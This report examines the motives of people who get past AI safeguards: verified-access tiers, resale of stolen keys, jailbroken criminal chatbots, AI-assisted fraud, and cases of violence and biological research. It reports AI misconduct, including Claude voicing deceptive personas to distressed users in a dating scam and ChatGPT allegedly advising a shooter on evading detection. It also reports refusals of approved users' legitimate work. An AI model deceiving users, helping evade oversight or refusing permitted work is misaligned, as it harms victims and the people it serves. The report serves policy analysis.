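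| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and proof of professional testing |
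| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also a detailed review involving the US government |

At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, though people can avoid the last rule by not stating their intent.

Checking somebody's passport does not show why they want to find a flaw. Professional experience is not much better evidence of motive, because attack and defence require many of the same skills. In one spying operation that Anthropic investigated, two of the operators were Chinese university students. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another, so they could have truthfully described a career in security. An honest employee may also take a bribe or develop a grudge after passing the check.

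Criminals can also pass as someone else. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used automated tools to get past identity checks on trading sites and took over sessions that real people had just verified. The group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Other groups have tried to get restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

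Some of the information Anthropic asks for is better evidence of motive than a passport is. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. A testing firm can show that it was recently credited with reporting a flaw. Permission and past disclosure, two of the signs of good faith described above, are harder to fake than a sentence in a chat. But they are evidence of earlier conduct, and the case of the extortionist who claimed two bounty payments shows how someone could build a respectable record while committing crimes.

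An identity check is more useful for making people accountable. Verified users know that the provider can connect their requests to a real name, and a banned user can't return just by using a new email address. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data, with some exceptions, so that it can watch for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds any. This may deter a security professional with a career to lose, but it is less likely to deter a spy whose government approves of the work or somebody using a stolen identity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many verified users it has removed, a figure that would give some idea of how often the checks let the wrong people through.

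Verification also favours people with employers and certificates. Independent researchers can apply only for Anthropic's lowest level, however skilled they are. Approval doesn't always end the refusals. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* mentions users whose approved exemptions the system failed to recognise. The schemes are for people who use a model to protect other software, so they do little for an academic who wants to test the model's own biology safeguards, which Anthropic keeps in place at every level.

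Anthropic has also found a way to make users' motives matter less. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore gives some customers only a finished product, such as a list of flaws in their own code with suggested repairs. These customers can't ask Mythos for an attack. This suits a company that wants its software fixed, whatever the motives of the employee who runs the scan. But a professional tester may have to carry out the attack to prove that a flaw is real, and so still needs the provider's trust.

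## Profit from access, tools and fraud

Some people attack safeguards to make money or avoid spending it. Some of them sell access to models, often through stolen accounts. Others sell unrestricted chatbots or attack tools with a built-in model. Still others use a model in their own fraud or theft. All of them should lose interest once an attack costs more than it earns, but a safeguard that makes one of these businesses unprofitable may barely affect another.

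Bounty hunters also get paid for jailbreaks, but by the provider, who wants to know about the flaw. Someone who sells a jailbroken chatbot loses money when the provider finds out about it.

### Selling access

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually gets an API key, a password that its software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense. People sell these keys, as well as chatbot accounts and proxy services, which pass customers' requests to a provider under other names.

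Many buyers want a lower price rather than fewer refusals. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts on cybercrime forums, where members kept reaching their usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts. Other buyers want a model that isn't offered where they live. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. These buyers need to get past account rules, but may never ask for anything the model would refuse.

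A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 abused the company's Azure OpenAI Service, selling access and a way around refusals. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, members collected customers' login details from public sources, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access to the altered services. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that buyers also got detailed instructions for making illicit content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The sellers may have cared only about money, but they knowingly accepted the harm to the people shown.

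In December 2024, Microsoft took the network to court, suing ten people it could not yet name. A judge then let it seize a website the group depended on, which disrupted the service, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced an amended complaint that named the four main developers, who were from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. SC Media UK's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global GenAI Cybercrime Network* mentions two more developers in the United States and says the original complaint drew a strong reaction from members. Seizing a website can hurt people who sell access more than another refusal would, because customers need to be able to find the seller, but it doesn't affect a thief who keeps stolen keys for personal use.

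Some of the thieves in Anthropic's September 2026 report did this. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training a model on another company's outputs without permission). Except in one distillation case, the misuse involved only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

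ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Suspected affiliates of the group took AI keys from victims' systems during break-ins. Anthropic lists resale among their sources of income, alongside extortion, direct theft and bounties, but most of the cases it describes in detail involve affiliates using the keys themselves. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain in that time.

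This makes commercial sense if keys are cheap. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a forum post that directed readers to a Telegram reseller offering Claude keys for $4. That is one advertised price, and a key with a high spending limit might sell for much more. Still, a thief who expects a large ransom from the next victim has little reason to sell a key for $4. Anthropic notes that a stolen key also provides free computing and cover, because the attack appears under the real customer's name. The thief still has to deal with the model's refusals, though.

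Some sellers advertise access they don't have. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, passed customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic login details. The group then sold those details to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues also saw a notable increase in 2026 in scams involving fake Claude access and fake upgrades to its most expensive plan. The provider's restrictions don't hurt these sellers and may even help them, since a product that is hard to get legally attracts people willing to risk buying from a stranger.

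According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Some proxy services likewise save their paying customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers.

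Bans seldom seem to put access sellers out of business. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that people linked to Alibaba were using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A reseller platform whose customers included virologists returned within days of a ban, and its operator routed biology questions that Claude would refuse to other companies' models. A seller with spare accounts can treat each ban as a routine business expense. The business would stop making money only if accounts were banned faster than the seller could replace them, or if customers got tired of losing service. Switching to another model also costs the seller little, because it can offer whichever one customers want.

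### Selling chatbots and attack tools

Sellers of dark AI services, which offer chatbots that answer everything, have tried both mainstream and open models. A mainstream model usually gives better answers, but the seller needs a new jailbreak whenever the provider blocks the old one. With an open model, the seller has to pay for computers to run it, but no outsider can update it to refuse requests.

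WormGPT was the best-known early criminal chatbot. Forum threads about it and about jailbreaks became more common a few months after ChatGPT's release, but Hughes and colleagues never found more than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time. They also quote the self-described developers of an unnamed criminal chatbot that had been widely reported on. The developers said that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. A seller who says this in public has either given up on finding customers or wants police attention to stop. The developers also complained about how the press had portrayed them, and the service soon left the market.

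Other people then used WormGPT as a brand name for tools built on different models. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two versions sold by subscription through Telegram. Cato Networks, a security company, tested them and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's Grok. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the Grok version appeared to be only the commercial model with added instructions.

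DIG AI appeared in 2025, and people could use it without registering. According to eSecurity Planet's *DIG AI*, its operator claimed to run it on "ChatGPT Turbo", but the researchers who found the service did not verify this. In August 2026, Ticong's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* described another service with its own website and Telegram community. Researchers could not confirm the claims made about it. More is known about three other products from 2026, and the table compares them with the two later versions of WormGPT.

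| Product | Date | Price | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, sold by xzin0vich | October 2024 | Subscription | Mixtral |
| WormGPT, sold by keanu | February 2025 | Subscription | Grok |
| AI Pentest Checker, from Trim | June 2026 | Free for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 |
| Kriminal.ai | Reported August 2026 | Limited free plan; $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok; also Claude, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 |
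| Luciferus | August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on a forum; $22 to $47.14 on its website | Possibly Qwen |

Maor, working for Cato Networks, followed a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. In March 2026, Trim joined a cybercrime forum and gave away a guide to jailbreaking Claude, which Trim claimed to depend on for income. Trim wrote openly in the post that a newcomer had to earn trust by offering something of value. In June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses and produces a finished report in under ten minutes. Claude handles the most serious flaws, and GLM-5, an open Chinese model, writes the reports on how to exploit them. The product also includes fourteen ordinary scanning tools, so much of it would still work without either model.

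Trim seems to have given away a jailbreak to build a reputation that would later bring in money, though doing so looks like status-seeking. It is unclear whether the plan worked. Maor calls the result a commercially deployed platform, but Trim was offering free trials and looking for partners to help make money from it. Trim had little reason to give up if Claude's safeguards improved, since the March guide listed several other models to try after a refusal.

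Kriminal.ai is on the open web, where Google lists it and customers pay in cryptocurrency through an ordinary-looking checkout. It runs on other companies' models, although its sellers told forum members that it wasn't a jailbreak of somebody else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* bases this finding on the website's code, which named the suppliers and linked to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) dates the research to 19 August. The chatbot also identified its model as Grok when asked, but ThreatDown rightly treats that as weaker evidence than the code. The operators also have access to Claude, but the code doesn't show how they get it.

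Kriminal's customers pay more than they would for an ordinary chatbot with similar abilities, presumably because Kriminal doesn't refuse their requests. The cheapest paid plan costs about 6.5 cents a message if the customer uses the whole allowance. Single messages cost 10 cents with Grok and 15 cents with Claude. The homepage listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If these figures are true, most customers had barely tried it. At 10 cents each, the messages would have brought in $1,840, although subscribers pay whether or not they use their allowance.

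ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the service. The payment company, for example, sees a payment but not what the customer bought. Closing the service completely could take a dozen complaints to different companies. But xAI supplies the model for all ordinary chats, so it could interrupt most of the business alone, at least until the operators opened a new account or moved to another model. Moving would be fairly easy because they already have accounts with other suppliers.

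Luciferus is an uncensored AI service marketed to people who are tired of jailbreaks that stop working. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude jailbreaks*, Markovic (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum on 24 August. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sophos couldn't verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The forum and the website gave different prices, and Sophos had no explanation for the difference. When researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it supplied code, but they did not run it.

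A seller who uses an open model doesn't have to repair jailbreaks but does have to pay for computers. According to Trim's guide, a rented server that could run an uncensored version of GLM-5 cost about $3 an hour. Running it all the time for a 30-day month would cost $2,160, so a seller charging $35 would need 62 customers to cover it. Luciferus may have quite different costs, but expenses like these might lead a small seller to prefer a rented mainstream model, even if its jailbreaks need constant repair.

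Few criminals seem to need a specialist AI product. ReliaQuest, another security company, reviewed dark-web forums and found that members increasingly manipulated mainstream models or moved to uncensored open ones instead of investing in dedicated criminal models. Hughes and colleagues saw advertisements for new dark AI services on most major forums until late 2024, but discussion of them had been falling since early that year. New services appeared in 2026, so people still think they can sell them, but this is not evidence that many people buy them.

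### Using a model in fraud and theft

Fraudsters who use a model get their income from victims, so they don't have to sell it to anyone. Refusals are often a minor obstacle because a romantic message or a polite letter from a lawyer is harmless in most conversations, and the provider can't tell from the words alone that the sender is lying.

Anthropic presents one case under scams and fraud, a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The apps promised real people, but during two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, which Claude voiced in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so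 that suspicious customers would stay.

Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. The studio's main difficulty was getting access, and it used Chinese resellers to obtain and rotate accounts. Anthropic's account rules therefore hindered the studio more than Claude's refusals did, and the resellers also earned money from the fraud.

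OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar schemes. A network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. Another scheme in the report involved fake legal services, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), published a few months earlier, describes networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. People did all of this work before, so the model mainly saves the networks wages and lets them work in more languages.

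Some businesses sell deception to clients instead of taking money from the people they deceive. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. The political positions it took appeared to depend on who was paying. Anthropic couldn't confirm who the clients were and found little sign that real readers responded, so the clients may have got little for their money.

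A fraudster may also use political content to attract victims. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who had run a pro-Trump Telegram channel for five years, with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, they used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini, along with stolen keys, to write posts, steal passwords and run a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at the channel's American audience. Someone who saw only the requests for political posts might have thought the motive was ideological.

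Thieves can make far more from one successful attack than a chatbot seller makes from a subscriber. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to force the company to pay a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking thief who demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The thief later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, reusing methods that had already worked, with slight changes for each target.

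A thief who could gain sums like these can still come out ahead after many refusals and replacement accounts. Anthropic argues that automation lowers the cost of each attack but barely changes the possible takings, so victims who used to be too much trouble become worth attacking. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data.

Fraudsters may also use different models at different stages of their work, together with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies to its human staff, and a third to make pictures. A ban by one provider then interrupts only one part of the business, so it is hard for any provider to know whether a banned fraudster has stopped.

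OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate relies on OpenAI's internal data and counts uses, not money or victims. One scammer's script can reach thousands of people, while a person who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves.

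### Evidence from criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues tested how much AI had changed ordinary cybercrime, using messages between criminals and would-be criminals in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. A search for AI terms found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. The team sorted these by topic with software and read 3,202 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later read another 575 threads from a sample that ran to 10 July 2026.

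The 3,202 threads are not a representative sample. About 600 were chosen at random, some of them within topics. A language model picked the other 2,600 or so, mostly for being about AI-assisted programming, and roughly a fifth of those were irrelevant. The researchers noticed that the model's selection was badly misleading by itself, because members talked about programming with AI much less than it suggested. Other uses were far more common in the random threads. This is a good reason to trust the study's general description more than any count made from the threads.

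Apart from speculation, most threads about dark AI services were requests for free access or complaints that the products couldn't write usable code without a lot of expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that such services had helped beginners learn or build working tools. They also found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw. Beginners could already get ready-made attack programs, some of them free, so they had little reason to use a chatbot that wrote worse ones.

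Ordinary coding assistants were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. Many of the satisfied users were describing their day jobs or hobbies. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for general programming, as legitimate companies did, but beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything worthwhile from it. Members would announce software they had finished with AI, then complain that nobody would pay for it. Prices for programming work were falling, and some people who discussed their finances were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs.

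The clearest changes were in businesses that already relied on volume. People used models to fill websites with text for advertising income, to write e-books, and to run romance scams. As more scammers used chatbots, potential victims became more suspicious, and some reportedly turned to chatbots for romance instead. One forum member advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more. A fraudster may therefore quit because there is too much competition, whether or not any safeguard has worked.

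The study also suggests that safeguards make misuse harder. Because copied jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots soon stop working, members spend time looking for new ones or turn to open models, which are slower and generally much less capable. By 2026 the jailbreaks they shared had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can't stop determined attackers but add enough difficulty to keep many schemes from growing. Their main advice to industry and the police is not to panic.

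The complaints support that conclusion for people who rely on other people's jailbreaks. They are weaker evidence about skilled programmers, who, as the researchers point out, may not need a jailbreak at all. A mainstream model will usually help with a database or an error message, even if the finished software is for a crime, so safeguards against writing malware do little to hinder someone who only needs that kind of help.

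### Why companies see a larger change

Companies that study or sell AI tend to describe a more dramatic change. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* says that criminal use has moved from experiments to "industrialization" and that the barrier to entry has collapsed. Anthropic writes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* takes a middle position, closer to that of Hughes and colleagues. It finds that criminals use AI mostly to speed up routine work and have been slower than expected to adopt fully automatic hacking.

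The sources partly disagree because they study different people. The Cambridge forums are open to anyone, so they are a good place to find beginners and small-time fraudsters. A gang that steals passenger records has no reason to post about its methods there. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought large gains, they would expect to see guides and tools for sale on the forums. This is plausible for methods that people can make money by selling, but less convincing for a group that earns more by keeping a method to itself. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

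Anthropic can see what its customers ask Claude to do, including things they would never mention on a forum. But its September report covers only selected cases, so there could be dozens of alarming cases and a much larger number of failures, with no way to compare the two from the report. A provider also can no longer see an operation once the customer moves to another model. Anthropic's claim that lone criminals can now do what once took a team is well supported in particular cases, but those cases don't show what usually happens when a criminal uses a chatbot.

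Security firms often start from advertisements or from criminal products they have tested. These are useful evidence of what is for sale but poor evidence of how many people buy it, since sellers exaggerate and researchers seldom see sellers' accounts. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat, because their customers pay for protection. A single company's tone can also change from one sentence to the next, as when Trend Micro expects criminal AI to get better in 2026 but not to "explode".

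*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco Talos, tests the Cambridge findings more rigorously. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs that people had left on computers while using AI coding tools. The logs record what attackers asked for and what they got. Talos found that safeguards offered little protection and that most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. One person built a tool for knocking websites offline and apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic program.

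However, the logs match the forums on skill. Novices could make things that technically worked but struggled to improve them, while experts built highly effective systems. One operator who knew bulk email well but had little programming experience got a model to build a large mailing system, then spent a substantial share of the five recorded sessions having it repair faults that its own changes had introduced. Talos therefore contradicts Hughes and colleagues mainly on safeguards, and even there the two groups of people differ. Forum members complained that they couldn't find a jailbreak to copy, whereas the people in the logs had their own projects and could explain a request again if the model declined. Logs from long projects will also include few people who gave up at the first refusal.

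Neither source establishes how often safeguards make profit-seekers stop, but both describe some who switched to other models. One attacker in the Talos logs abandoned a restricted model for an uncensored one, which completed the task. Anthropic gives a larger commercial example. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wanted answers about cybersecurity from leading American models to train its own. It gave up on Claude Fable after the safeguards made the effort less productive, then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards stopped Zhipu's attacks on Fable but did less to protect the industry as a whole.

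Prices might better show how much safeguards hinder criminals. In 2023, a forum member was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest that changes in such prices could show whether safeguards on image generators are working, since few people would pay for a picture they could easily make themselves. A natural test came in early 2026, when Grok began producing sexual images of real people with very few restrictions. If safeguards had been keeping prices up, prices should have fallen then, but nobody appears to have published the figures. Although competition and cheaper computing can also lower prices, such data would depend less on what criminals say about themselves or which cases companies publish.

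## Intent to cause serious harm

Some people try to get past safeguards because they want help hurting somebody. Others want something else, such as a political result, and accept that people will get hurt in the process. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would be satisfied if nobody suffered. An extortionist would be satisfied as long as he got the ransom, but a man who plans to poison his former wife wants her to suffer.

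A refusal may deter people who hurt others as a means to an end, since they may have other ways of reaching that end and may drop a plan that becomes too difficult. People who want the harm itself can use a knife or a car instead of the chatbot. But whether someone wants the harm itself is a poor guide to how much damage they will do. An engineer who designs a missile may feel nothing about the people it hits, while an angry man may hate only one neighbour.

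Extortionists and fraudsters act mostly for money, but money is a much weaker motive for people who want to hurt someone they know, plan public violence, seek biological or chemical weapons, or work for a state or a political cause.

### Hurting someone they know

Revenge has long been a motive for computer crime, but providers' public reports contain little about people who use a chatbot to hurt a partner, relative or colleague. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, which would exclude a case such as a jealous man trying to read his girlfriend's messages.

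Court cases provide some of the missing evidence. In 2025, James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed to plead guilty to stalking a university professor online. According to the Guardian's account of the court papers, he harassed her for years, then set up chatbots that used her name and personal details, chatted sexually with strangers and gave out her home address. He apparently didn't need a jailbreak, because the sites he used are meant for inventing characters. A provider can't tell from a character's description that it depicts a real woman who didn't consent.

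People with a private grudge usually know more about the victim than any model does, including where she lives and what frightens her. They may want a model mainly to save work or disguise themselves. Such requests are hard to refuse because many have innocent versions, such as an adult asking for a message in a friend's style as a birthday joke. A quick way for victims to complain might therefore protect them better than stricter refusals. Florence was also extremely persistent, but he directed most of his effort at the victim rather than at a safeguard.

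### Planning public violence

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before the vehicle exploded. He had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion, according to the Associated Press's *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (2025). Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was barely damaged. In notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call" about the country's troubles. He also wrote that he wanted relief from memories of comrades he had lost and people he had killed.

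On that account, he wanted attention and relief, and harm to bystanders was at most something he accepted. FOX 13 Seattle's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* reports that officials read his writings as showing he did not intend to kill anyone else. But the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, thought he had probably planned a more damaging attack, according to Fortune (2025). The police department's final report concluded that the device could have caused mass casualties, according to a summary by the document archive The Black Vault. Anyone who sets off such a device at a hotel entrance accepts a serious risk to other people, whatever he writes beforehand. The public may never learn much more about his motive, because the Department of Defense classified his manifesto and federal authorities took over the investigation.

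There is no evidence that Livelsberger broke a safeguard. The prompts that police released were in plain English, with none of the usual signs of a jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel*. He asked at least 17 questions within an hour, about explosives, guns and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by the police news site Police1, that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. It is unclear whether the chatbot refused to answer any of his questions.

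Police and OpenAI disagreed about how much the answers mattered. McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer", and an assistant sheriff said ChatGPT had been instrumental in making the plan work. Yet federal investigators said some of the explosives had not gone off as Livelsberger probably intended. He had military training and an internet connection, so a refusal might have delayed him only as long as it takes to use a search engine. He may never have needed to get past a refusal, so it is impossible to know whether he would have tried.

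The Tumbler Ridge attacker spent far more time with a chatbot and did evade a safeguard. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a secondary school and wounded 27 before killing herself.

OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and staff then reviewed it. They banned it for breaking the rules but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, confirmed only that the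 company had contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The monitoring worked once, but the ban failed because the shooter logged in with another account, which requires no technical skill. It is less certain whether the model refused her requests. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes an amended complaint that survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia filed against OpenAI in December 2026. The plaintiffs quote her chat logs and allege that ChatGPT went along with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, gave her advice on firearms and, when she mentioned the closed account, advised her on how to avoid detection in future.

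Mother Jones magazine had made a similar allegation in September, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Chat logs are better evidence than anyone's memory, but the plaintiffs chose the extracts and no court has yet ruled on what they prove. If the allegations are accurate, the model's responses explained how to defeat the safeguards, so Van Rootselaar did not have to work it out herself.

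The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI's threat specialists urged the company to report the first account and that its leaders refused. Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI would report the same account today, because its staff no longer require a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. That change should catch more people like Van Rootselaar. It will also lead to reports about people who write violent fantasies and never act on them, and nobody outside the company can weigh these effects without knowing how many such conversations there are.

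The logs suggest that she wanted to be notorious as well as to kill. She had ChatGPT write an imaginary news story and an encyclopedia entry about her violence. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy, alleging that the woman advised Van Rootselaar for months and agreed to livestream the attack. Even if every log is genuine, it will be hard to tell how much ChatGPT contributed beyond what this woman and the rest of the internet provided. A coroner's inquest will consider the role of AI, the source of the weapons and the availability of mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

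Cases like these have worried Foushee and Thompson, members of the US House of Representatives, who wrote to AI companies that chatbots had reinforced plans for violence that they should have discouraged. Their concern is reasonable, but conversations that investigators found after attacks can't show how many people had similar conversations and hurt nobody, or how many gave up after a refusal.

### Seeking biological or chemical weapons

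Very few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological or chemical weapons. One of the best studied is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and taught that killing could benefit the victim's soul. Its leaders turned to mass killing after its candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. In 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

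Aum's beliefs made mass death acceptable, even welcome, but its leaders also had practical reasons for particular attacks. In 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land dispute that involved the group. They attacked the subway hoping to disrupt police raids they expected. An outsider might have thought harm was the aim or a means, depending on whether they knew only about the prophecies or only about the lawsuit.

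Aum worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years, continuing through accidents and failed attacks. It had money, property and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks killed nobody. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, found that the biological programme failed while the chemical programme achieved much more.

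A refusal would probably not discourage a group like Aum, which had already accepted years of failure. An adviser who could explain what had gone wrong might have helped it a great deal. But the same history is somewhat reassuring, because several educated people worked on biological weapons for years, with generous funding, and still could not make one that worked. They probably lacked practical experience, among other things, and a chatbot may not be able to provide all of it. We can't tell from one group in the 1990s how many others would be as persistent or make the same mistakes.

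The users in the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 were working scientists, and none resembled Asahara. The company says it does not assert that they intended harm. Some studied viruses in ways that could help with vaccines or make the viruses more dangerous. Others redesigned venoms and toxins, work that might lead to painkillers or weapons.

In the case that attracted the most attention, customers of the reseller platform for virologists wanted help with a grant application about altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Basu (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the work was intended for a military research institute. Anthropic inferred from later documents that the research had gone beyond a proposal. By then, Claude was helping to edit text that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

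The scientists differed in how hard they tried and how much help they got. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. The safeguards kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a different group of viruses in about an hour. The safeguards let that request through, along with most of the work on toxins, because they mainly exist to stop novices from making known weapons.

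Almost every sign that made Anthropic suspicious also has an innocent explanation. The users hid their locations, but anyone in a country where Claude isn't available has to do that to use it at all. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Military institutes also study how to protect people against disease. One researcher asked Claude to keep the names of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, and may have done so to hide a weapons programme or only to follow a confidentiality rule. Several such signs together justify investigating, but they don't establish the users' intent.

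Anthropic also argues that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated people, because a capable weapons programme would disguise its requests as medical ones. That is plausible, but it means an innocent explanation can't prove that someone's intent is harmless.

Scientists in a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers. Anthropic points out that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, and cites a former senior official's recollection that some learned the truth only after promotion. If a modern programme worked this way, an AI provider could correctly conclude that a user meant no harm and still be helping to make a weapon.

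Outsiders can't check any of this. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media had repeated them without asking questions. Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their products are. A single social media post carries little weight, but the complaint about verification is fair. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because, it said, identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents anyone from asking for their side.

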